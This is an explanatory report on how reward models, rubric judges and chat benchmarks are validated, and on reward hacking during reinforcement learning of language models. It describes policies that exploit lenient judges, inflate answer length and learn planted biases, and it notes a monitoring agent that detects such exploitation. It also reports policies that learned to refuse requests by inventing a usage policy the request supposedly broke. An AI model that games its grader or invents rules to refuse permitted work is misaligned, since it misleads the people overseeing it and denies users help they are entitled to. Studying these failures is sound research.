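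Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) had trouble meeting this condition in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained policies to write stories, using preferences from LLM judges with up to 14 billion parameters. Some judges gave immediate verdicts and others reasoned first. The gold model, a 32-billion-parameter judge that also gave immediate verdicts, agreed with Reddit users' votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories. In seven of eight matched comparisons, it gave higher ratings to the policies trained with immediate-verdict judges. But when a different, much larger model compared stories for 80 prompts, it chose those policies' stories in only 42 cases.

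In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy that the gold model rated higher began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time can't detect this kind of repetition, because it is visible only across many of the policy's stories.

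## Reward-model benchmarks and the models trained from them

A lab that builds reward models usually has many candidates, and the only sure way to learn which one trains the best policy is to train a policy with each. Few labs can afford that. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models but ran reinforcement learning with only 17.

Labs therefore score candidate reward models on a benchmark first. The proxy metric is a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark, and the trusted metric is the quality of the policy trained with it. The gold-model experiments of 2022 offered some support for this shortcut, because reward models with the same validation loss seemed equally robust to optimization. Later results have been much less encouraging, at least for reinforcement learning.

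### Ranking accuracy

For each prompt, the benchmark contains one preferred answer, y⁺, and one or more rejected answers, y⁻. The reward model r passes if it gives the preferred answer the highest score. Ranking accuracy is the share of prompts it passes:

accuracy = (prompts where r(y⁺) > r(y⁻) for every rejected answer) / (all prompts)

Reward models and evaluation metrics such as COMET both turn a text into a score, but researchers tend to validate them differently. They often judge metrics by correlation across whole systems, and reward models by how accurately they rank answers to the same prompt. Ranking accuracy is the more relevant test for optimization, because best-of-n and reinforcement learning also depend on comparing answers to one prompt.

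The first widely used reward-model benchmark was RewardBench, from 2024, which pairs one preferred answer with one rejected answer. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, usually with one preferred answer and three rejected ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. It covers factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as "Answer without the letter u"), mathematics, safety and staying on topic. A sixth part has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". For these, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

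Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original, partly because the chance level is lower. Scores on the two benchmarks also agreed less closely for outside developers' reward models than for the ones Malik and colleagues had trained themselves. They read this as a possible sign that outside developers had tuned their models to the first RewardBench, which would mean the benchmark had itself become a target of optimization. This is weak evidence, because the outside models also differ more in design, which would reduce the agreement anyway.

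### Choosing answers with 113 reward models

To test whether RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-n performance, Malik and colleagues used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained by imitation, to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. For each prompt, each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the average results of the answers they selected.

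This is much better evidence than the usual cross-model correlation, because every data point is the outcome of an actual optimization. But the optimization was light, with a KL divergence of at most 1.8, and it involved only one policy. The researchers tried stronger policies, but so many of the 16 answers were already correct that the choice of reward model made too little difference to measure well.

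### Training with 17 reward models

The results from reinforcement learning were very different. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu policy with 17 of their reward models and averaged its results over nine tests. Before training, the policy scored 54.1. The best-of-16 column uses a different set of tests, so its figures can be compared only with each other.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After reinforcement learning |
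|---|---|---|---|
| 9 built on Tulu models, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 built the same way, but with flipped preference labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| 2 built on Tulu, with different training prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

In the first row, a 19-point difference in benchmark score had practically no effect on the trained policy. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. The three highest scorers, in the last row, barely improved the policy, and a weaker KL penalty didn't close the gap.

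Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and training result is 0.72. Without the three models trained on flipped labels, it is −0.72. Those three inflate the correlation, just as the terrible translation systems made almost any metric look good. For best-of-16, the correlation is still 0.66 without those three reward models.

The failure of the Llama-based reward models is hard to explain. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a base model, and these three reward models were the best of the 17 at picking among the Tulu policy's own answers. Malik and colleagues found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own base model's family, but they didn't show that this causes the failure. The other benchmarks they checked, including the first RewardBench, didn't predict training results any better.

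The first row may also be flat partly because the researchers reported each policy's best checkpoint over a variety of settings. A reward model that ruined its policy late in training would therefore look as good as one that never did.

### Equal accuracy, unequal policies

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, removed differences in base model from the comparison. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which also served as the policy, and flipped a different share of the preference labels for each. Every reward model took a turn as the gold model while the other nine served as proxies, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, the researchers calculated how much of the possible gain the proxy achieved:

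share of gain = (gold score after optimizing the proxy − gold score before) / (gold score after optimizing the gold model − gold score before)

The Spearman correlation between RewardBench accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Accuracy was therefore informative, but reward models with similar accuracy still produced policies of quite different quality. The conditions were also favourable, because these reward models differed only in their labels, while a lab's real candidates differ in many more ways.

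The most predictive kind of comparison also depended on the optimization method. The most predictive test pairs for best-of-n paired a middling answer with a poor one, while those for reinforcement learning paired a very good answer with a middling one. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because reinforcement learning pushes the policy further, into a range where most answers are good and the reward model has to distinguish the better ones. A benchmark full of obvious mistakes doesn't test whether a reward model can make those finer distinctions.

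The benchmark's rank correlation with reinforcement-learning results also fell as GPT-4o paraphrased a growing share of its prompts, even though the paraphrases kept the same meaning. The correlation with best-of-n results was less sensitive to the paraphrasing.

### The spread of the scores

Ranking accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. Best-of-n ignores this too, but reinforcement learning doesn't. In a simplified setting where answers have nothing in common, each training step changes the log probability of an answer y, relative to the others, in proportion to

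push = π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the policy's current probability of giving that answer, r(y) is its score and V is the average score of the policy's answers.

Suppose a policy gives three answers equally often. One reward model scores them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and another scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. Both rank the answers correctly, so they have the same accuracy, and best-of-n would pick the same answer with either. But the push towards the best answer is 0.4/3, or about 0.13, with the first and 0.01/3, or about 0.003, with the second, so training with the second would be 40 times slower at the start.

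Razin, Wang and colleagues proved a general version of this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). When a reward model gives a policy's answers similar scores, the objective is almost flat and the policy improves slowly, no matter how accurately the reward model ranks the answers. How much the scores vary depends on which policy produced the answers, so the same reward model can work well for training one policy and poorly for another.

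Developers often rescale the scores in each training batch to a standard deviation of 1. This would remove the difference in my example if the batch held only that prompt, but a real batch holds many. If a reward model's scores vary widely between prompts and little between answers to the same prompt, rescaling the batch leaves most of the problem in place.

### Errors that help

Ranking accuracy also counts every mistake equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, used the push formula to sort mistakes into harmful, harmless and beneficial ones.

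Beneficial reward-model errors are the most surprising kind. In one simulation, a policy has five answers: a rare excellent one, a common mediocre one and three bad ones. The table shows how the first training step pushes each answer, both with the true scores and with a faulty reward model that gives the mediocre answer −1.

| Answer | Probability | True score | Push with true scores | Push with the faulty score |
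|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.05 | 1 | +0.05 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.8 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each bad answer | 0.15 | −1 | −0.15 | −0.015 |

With the true scores, the mediocre answer gets eight times the push of the excellent one because it is more common. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time. The average score is then close to 0.8 and the excellent answer has almost no probability, so every push is close to zero and training stalls. With the faulty score, only the excellent answer gains probability, so the policy converges on it directly. Shang and colleagues proved that the delay from using the true scores can be arbitrarily long if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start.

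This depends on the answers being unrelated. If the mediocre answer resembles the excellent one, the same error is harmful, because rewarding the mediocre answer makes both more probable, and penalizing it can keep the policy from ever reaching the excellent one.

An error is usually harmless if the answer's score stays below the policy's average, because training makes the answer less likely anyway. The exception is an excellent answer that the reward model scores too low. Errors on very rare answers are also harmless for a while. In the proof, the probability below which such an error is harmless shrinks exponentially with the length of training. In the three-answer example at the start of this report, the first training step pushes the good answer A about 19 times as hard as the rare, overrated answer C, so early training improves the policy, even though C would eventually dominate.

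The familiar harmful error is giving a bad answer the highest score. A less obvious one is giving a middling score to a bad answer that the policy often produces, because the policy can get stuck producing it. Shang and colleagues demonstrated this by training Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two instructions at once. When each instruction earned half a point and one was much easier, the model could end up learning only the easy one. When only answers that satisfied both were rewarded, the model learned both instructions in roughly half the runs and neither in the rest.

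### Thirteen reward models and four policies

Shang and colleagues then trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination. Another reward model, ArmoRM, served as the gold model. They compared ordinary accuracy with a version that does not penalize a wrong ranking if all the rejected answers score below the policy's average. The lenient version usually predicted the gains better, but no version's correlation with the gains reached 0.4, even when they measured accuracy on the prompts they used for training.

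Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a worse predictor of the training gains, with Spearman correlations of −0.24 and −0.40 for two Llama models, −0.89 for OLMo-2-1B and +0.18 for Qwen3-1.7B. The researchers dropped the questions with several right answers and used ArmoRM to determine which of the remaining answers were better, so these accuracies are not the official benchmark scores. The −0.89 is less alarming than it looks because all 13 reward models improved OLMo, by 0.21 to 0.28 points.

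The effect of a reward model can depend heavily on the policy it is used to train. A 1.8-billion-parameter reward model from the InternLM family had about average accuracy on the training prompts, 82.8%, and gave OLMo the largest gain of all 13 reward models. But it damaged the smaller Llama model so badly that a GPT-4 judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's less than 1% of the time. Its accuracy on the RewardBench 2 questions was the second lowest, so the benchmark would have been a useful warning in this case. But the only reward model with lower accuracy on those questions worked well for both Llama models.

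The choice of gold model matters at least as much. For the smaller Llama model, the correlation between accuracy on the training prompts and the gain is −0.11 with ArmoRM as the gold model and +0.76 with a reward model from the Skywork family. Five of the 13 proxies in the second test were also Skywork models. These probably share many of the gold model's scoring tendencies, so they both agree with it and train policies that it scores highly. The experiments show that such a correlation can change sign with the policy or the gold model, but I wouldn't conclude from them that high accuracy is bad for training.

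### Checking the judge's reasons

Many newer reward models are LLM judges that write an assessment before giving a verdict, so readers can check why they prefer an answer. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than a percentage point on each of three benchmarks. Each judge was used to train a Qwen3-8B policy, which earned a point when the judge preferred its answer to a reference answer and lost one otherwise. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

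The difference showed up in the judges' reasons. In one example, a user describes freezing during a presentation. A judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply to the clinical one, but only because the sympathetic reply uses bullet points. A policy trained with that judge could learn to write bullet points. On HelpSteer3, one of the three benchmarks, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts were based on reasons that didn't match the reference explanation, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

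Lai and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter score, the share of comparisons in which the judge gets both the verdict and the reasons right. They used Gemini 3 Pro to write the reference explanations, drawing on human comments where these existed, and to check whether the judge's reasons matched them. Its assessments agreed well with human ones on a sample of 53.

The stricter score correlated with the trained policies' average results at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for plain accuracy. But these correlations come from only seven trained policies, including the collapsed RRM-32B run. Without that run, plain accuracy correlates at 0.65 to 0.81 and the stricter score at 0.81 to 0.92. The stricter score still correlates better, but six policies are too few to establish a difference of that size.

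The experiments that trained the judges give better evidence. Rewarding an 8-billion-parameter judge only for correct verdicts raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the policy trained with it averaged 57.6, slightly below the 58.1 achieved with the original judge. Rewarding the judge only when both its verdict and its reasons were correct gave similar accuracy, 89.8%, but a policy that averaged 59.7. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the policy averaged 59.1 using the original judge, 59.4 using the judge rewarded for verdicts only, and 61.7 using the judge rewarded for verdicts and reasons.

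However, the policy that averaged 61.7 did slightly worse than the untrained Qwen3-8B on all five tests of mathematics, science, coding and following precise instructions. Its improvement came entirely from three tests of general conversation, at least two of which use LLM judges.

### Choosing a reward model

The 0.87 correlation from RewardBench 2 is a good reason to pick a high-scoring reward model for best-of-n, provided n is modest and the policy still makes many mistakes. For reinforcement learning, the benchmark is useful for discarding very poor reward models. It gives little reason to prefer a score of 68 to one of 55, and no reason to take the top model on the leaderboard without checking what it was built from. Malik and colleagues advise labs to take the data and training method of a high-scoring reward model and apply them to a model from the same lineage as their own policy.

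A lab can improve the test with little extra work by using prompts from its own training set and comparing the scores with the average for its own policy's answers, as Shang and colleagues did. The correlations are below 0.4, so the test can help with a shortlist but can't replace the training runs. Checking the reasons is also worthwhile for judges that explain their verdicts, since it would have raised doubts about RRM-32B before anyone trained a policy with it. Seven policies are too few to justify using the stricter score to rank judges with similar scores.

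## Rubric rewards graded by a cheap judge

Reading a judge's explanations is one way to find out what it rewards. Another is to fix the criteria in advance. In rubric-based training, each prompt comes with a checklist of weighted items. An LLM judge marks each item as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of items met:

reward = (total weight of the items met) / (total weight of all items)

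Some rubrics also list faults, such as false statements, and an answer earns the weight of each of these items by avoiding the fault. Developers use rubrics for medical advice, science questions and other tasks where no program can check the answer.

The table below adapts three items from a real rubric, with invented weights. The question is at what age children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Suppose the answer is "It mostly affects children aged 1 to 4, but can happen from about six months to six years. It becomes much rarer after age 5."

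| Item | Weight | Careful judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 1 to 4 as the most common age | 5 | met | met |
| Gives the wider age range at risk | 2 | met | met |
| Explains that the injury is rarer after 5 because ligaments and bones develop | 3 | not met | met |
| Reward | | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The lenient judge has made an error, because the answer never explains the decline. But a rubric reward can also go wrong when the judge makes no errors. If the answer added the false claim that the injury only affects the left arm, the reward would stay the same, because no item penalizes false statements. A better judge can't fix this second problem, rubric omission.

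### Agreement before training

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used a single judge's reward as the proxy metric and took the trusted metric from a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

Before training, they tested candidate judges on answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model they were about to train. The table compares two judges' marks with the panel's majority vote, as shares of all items.

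| Judge | Subject | Agreed | Wrongly credited | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (cheap) | Medical | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini (cheap) | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (more expensive) | Medical | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (more expensive) | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

Much of the 83% agreement comes from rejecting items that the answers plainly don't meet. The untrained model met only about 29% of the medical rubrics' weight. At that rate, roughly 31% of the credits GPT-4o-mini gave were wrong, compared with 16% for GPT-OSS-120B, and wrong credits are the errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

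### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues then trained the model for five passes over about 12,500 medical or 19,800 science prompts, once with each judge. Every 25 steps, they collected answers to 300 test prompts and picked out the items that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

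exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited items that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all newly credited items)

If the judge newly credits items worth 20 points and the panel unanimously rejects 8 points' worth, the rate is 40%.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% for medicine and between 19% and 28% for science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise under GPT-4o-mini as the 7-billion-parameter policy.

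A rising exploitation rate doesn't prove that the answers are getting worse. If the real improvements come early, the judge's mistakes will account for a growing share of later gains in its score. The panel's scores are a better guide to quality, and they show only mild overoptimization. In the medical run with the cheap judge, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was still 0.36 at step 450. Training on the cheap judge's score therefore improved the answers considerably by the panel's standards before that score stopped being informative.

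HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, showed the same pattern. GPT-4.1 graded the answers to 1,000 of its prompts.

| Training judge | Before training | Peak | Step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.214 | 0.293 (step 200) | 0.277 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.214 | 0.319 (step 350) | 0.316 |

The policy lost about a fifth of its gain after the peak when the cheap judge graded it, but kept nearly all of its gain with the stronger judge.

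### Three kinds of judge error

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues found 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited an item and the whole panel rejected it. They had GPT-5.4 describe why each error happened, and sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size:

- Partial credit (36.0%). The item has several requirements and the answer meets only some of them, for example by listing two symptoms instead of three.
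- Filling in gaps (34.6%). The judge credits something that the answer leaves unsaid, like the missing explanation in the nursemaid's elbow example.
- Loose matching (29.4%). The judge accepts a related idea, or an answer that is merely on the right topic.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same and barely changed during training. The policy could gain reward by producing more of the near misses that the judge had credited from the start, so it apparently didn't need to find an unusual exploit.

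### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier models at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions and sampled ten answers to each prompt. They then calculated the average log probability per token that the policy gives those answers, both with the rubric in its instructions and without it. The difference is the self-internalization gap:

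gap = (average log probability without the rubric) − (average log probability with the rubric)

If the two averages are −0.9 and −0.5, the gap is −0.4. A gap near zero means the policy answers much as it would if it could see the rubric.

This is a sensible yardstick because even the untrained model was good at following a rubric it could see. It earned a panel reward of 0.75 with the medical rubrics in its instructions, about twice the highest reward that the medical run trained with the cheap judge reached without them. So training mainly has to teach the policy to anticipate what the rubric will contain.

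In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 or more during training. Two curves that both rise for most of a run will correlate well anyway, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the training judge's score was highest at or near the end. So a developer could have used the gap to decide when to stop training.

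The gap can't detect rubric omission, however, because it measures progress towards answers that satisfy the rubric.

### A better judge with an incomplete rubric

What the rubrics left out mattered even in the runs with the stronger judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers to 500 medical prompts with those of the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained policy did worse.

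| | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors and other faults. This imbalance is natural, since it is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. But it means that adding material usually raises the score, even though each added claim may be wrong.

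The 78.4% preference is not quite neutral, because the instructions for judging without the rubric included a conciseness scale and stated that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, accurate answer. Still, LLM judges usually favour long answers, and a medical answer with more false claims is worse by any reasonable standard.

On HealthBench prompts, the trained policy's overall rating fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effect to HealthBench's rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults. That can't explain the smaller drop in ratings made without a rubric, because the policy had trained on the same unbalanced rubrics as before. A more likely reason is that its answers to these prompts became only 1.7 times as long, compared with 2.8 times on the others.

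The overall rating fell less under the stronger judge, by 0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 under the cheap judge.

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence linking the rubrics' imbalance to the longer, less accurate answers is only correlational. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, provide a more direct test on a task where a program can compute the true score. A small language model explains why an access-control system allowed or blocked a request. The true score rewards the model for citing the features that determined the decision and penalizes it for citing others. Training on the true score raised it from 0.731 to 0.871. When the researchers removed the penalty from the reward, the model began to cite more features. The reward reached 0.974, but the true score fell to 0.692.

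*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also reports evidence of the omission problem. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the grader, rubric training raised coverage by 5.5 points but lowered scores on physician-written criteria by 28.1 points. The trained model looked far better with a grader from the same family as the training judge, which showed coverage rising by 17.7 points and scores on the physician-written criteria falling by 8.2.

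Length can also become a problem with a judge that did well elsewhere. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained the same small model with five judges, keeping the rubrics fixed. In a HealthBench test with a tight length limit, the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge scored 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266. It hit the limit on 97% of its answers, so truncation probably explains much of the low score. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a simple length penalty during training halved answer length and raised the score from 0.296 to 0.314, although GPT-4o-mini was also the grader.

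Another approach is to repair the rubric before training. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one LLM writes bad answers that earn full marks, such as one that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A second LLM then revises the rubric to catch the fault. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of generating rubrics. *ClinAlign* (2026) reports that physicians' edits to draft rubrics also improved the models trained on them.

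### Rubric Dropout

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried changing which rubric items count during training. They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. As in the gold-model experiments, a stronger model provided the trusted score. This was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, both judges graded the policy's answers to benchmark prompts that were not in the training data.

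With an 8-billion-parameter policy, the gold score on HealthBench-Hard peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%. On ResearchQA, a set of science questions, the gold score fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% at step 600. Late in that run, every answer hit the length limit.

The remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's items at every training step. A template that satisfies "well organized" on any topic is then rewarded for it only when that item is kept. The training algorithm compares 16 answers to the same prompt, so the same items have to be dropped for all 16. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

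| Items dropped | HealthBench-Hard, peak | HealthBench-Hard, steps 400–600 | ResearchQA, peak | ResearchQA, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would give a better model than training with dropout to step 600. But finding the peak requires the expensive judge or a substitute such as the self-internalization gap.

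The medical gains may also be noise. The largest was 3.0 points, for a 4-billion-parameter policy that scored 26.2 with dropout and 23.2 without it, but a second run with the same dropout rate scored 23.1. The science gains are more convincing, ranging from 2.1 to 7.0 points across three model sizes.

Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens dropout. If two near-duplicate items each have a 50% chance of dropping out, both disappear only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tested a version that groups similar items and drops them together. It beat ordinary dropout in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points, though the 2.8-point gain is over the weaker of the two 4-billion-parameter runs.

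### Planting a bias on purpose

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which of a judge's weaknesses the policy will find. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known one. Their reward was a judge's ordinary score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature:

reward = ordinary score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

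The four features were particular words, blessings, self-praise and a fixed format. Each was tested on two datasets, and a 4-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. Within each dataset, exploitation started sooner when the feature had tended to appear in good answers early in training, probably because training on the ordinary score was already making the feature more common.

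The damage varied with the planted bias. The HealthBench score was 42.8 before training and rose to 47.4 after training without a planted bias. It fell to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise, but still rose slightly with a bonus for particular words (44.4) or for blessings (43.2).

Wang and colleagues also built an LLM agent to detect when the exploitation began. The agent could read the prompts, rubrics, answers and total rewards, but could not see the bonus separately. It found the onset in all six runs, and its best version was off by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor, which examined sampled steps one at a time, missed three of the six. Self-praise looks harmless in a single answer and becomes suspicious only when later answers contain far more of it than earlier ones. Since the policy exploited the bonus in all six runs, this test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false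 alarm.

### Where people did the grading

The trusted scores in these experiments come almost entirely from other language models. Yang and colleagues used no human graders for *Rubric Dropout*. In the planted-bias experiments, five of the researchers labelled 120 answers by hand, but only for whether the planted feature was visible, not for quality. On HealthBench, physicians wrote the criteria and GPT-4.1 applied them. There is good evidence that it can, as *Health-SCORE* (2026) notes that GPT-4.1 matched or exceeded physicians' average agreement in five of seven themes.

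Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 items in each field. The answers came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from the trained policies. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages accuracy scores for the "pass" and "fail" labels and has a maximum of 100. The three panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, and GPT-OSS-120B scored just over 80 in both. By this measure, the panel was no closer to the experts than GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger training judge, so some of the 15% to 28% exploitation rate under GPT-OSS-120B may reflect disagreement between models instead of mistakes by the judge.

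A policy can also learn to fool the trusted model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge and trained policies with smaller judges that had learned from its reasoning. The policies learned to refuse the user's request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and then declare the refusal appropriate. The gold judge gave these responses very high scores, though few human graders would have.

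In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), human experts preferred the rubric-trained model's research plans to the original model's in 70% of their assessments. They gave the rubric-trained model's plans an average score of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original model's.

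## Chat benchmarks validated against Chatbot Arena

Researchers can compare chat benchmarks with more than a million human votes, whereas the trusted scores in rubric training came mostly from other language models. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Willison (2025) writes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that investors now judge billions of dollars of investment by the resulting ranking. Researchers were still using Arena prompts in 2026, including Landesberg and Aouad and colleagues in their best-of-n experiments.

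Developers can't check every change to a model on the Arena, because a new model typically needs weeks to collect enough votes. Three cheaper benchmarks, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench, use an LLM judge instead of voters. The main evidence for their validity is how closely their rankings match the Arena's.

### How the scores work

The Arena fits the same Bradley–Terry model that reward models use, but with one score for each chatbot rather than each answer. Comparing win rates would be unfair because some chatbots face stronger opponents than others. Ignoring ties, a chatbot with a 100-point lead on the Arena's scale should win 64% of the votes, and one with a 20-point lead should win 53%.

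The three automatic benchmarks use fixed sets of prompts, and the usual judge for all of them is a version of GPT-4.

| Benchmark | Prompts | What the judge does | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 805 general instructions | Gives the probability that the answer beats GPT-4 Turbo's | $10 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 500 difficult prompts from the Arena | Compares the answer with an early GPT-4's on a five-point scale, in both orders | $20 |
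| MT-Bench | 80 questions, each with a follow-up | Scores the answer from 1 to 10 | $10 |

AlpacaEval began as a tool for developing a single research model, Alpaca. Its creators randomized the order of the two answers but did not control for length, because people in their data showed a preference for long answers similar to the judge's. After AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, models proved able to exploit the judge's preference much further than they probably could have exploited people's.

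### From 0.98 to 0.75

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) corrected AlpacaEval scores for answer length. Across 38 models, the correction raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, the highest of any benchmark they knew of.

Other researchers have found lower correlations for the same length-controlled scores. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Arena-Hard-Auto, reported 0.92 and 0.88 against two versions of the Arena ranking. *Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported 0.82, and *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) reported 0.75.

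This looks like Goodhart's law, with developers tuning their models to AlpacaEval until it stopped matching the Arena. But the studies also differ in other ways.

| Study | Models | Arena ranking used | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard-Auto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | 38 | Early 2024 | 0.98 | – |
| Li and colleagues | 20 | April 2024, English | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Li and colleagues | Same 20 | Hard English prompts, style-controlled | 0.88 | 0.95 |
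| Zhao and colleagues | 9 | 2024, English | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Liu and colleagues | 23 | April 2025 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Liu and colleagues | Same 23 | April 2025, style-controlled | 0.75 | 0.91 |

The correlation fell from 0.98 to 0.92 within weeks, which is too fast for tuning to explain. More likely, it fell because Li and colleagues used only the top 20 models that appeared on both leaderboards, and a correlation is lower when the models are closer in quality.

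The correlation also depends on the reference ranking. A style-controlled ranking adjusts the votes for answer length and formatting. In the 2025 study, switching to one lowered AlpacaEval's correlation from 0.82 to 0.75, although the models and their AlpacaEval scores stayed the same. In the 2024 study, switching to a style-controlled ranking on harder prompts lowered it from 0.92 to 0.88.

The correlation of 0.8214 reported in *Auto-Arena* is too imprecise to show a decline. With so few models, Spearman's ρ can take only certain values. Without ties, 0.8214 is possible with seven models but not with nine, so two of the nine may have had no AlpacaEval score. With seven models, a 95% confidence interval around 0.82 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.97.

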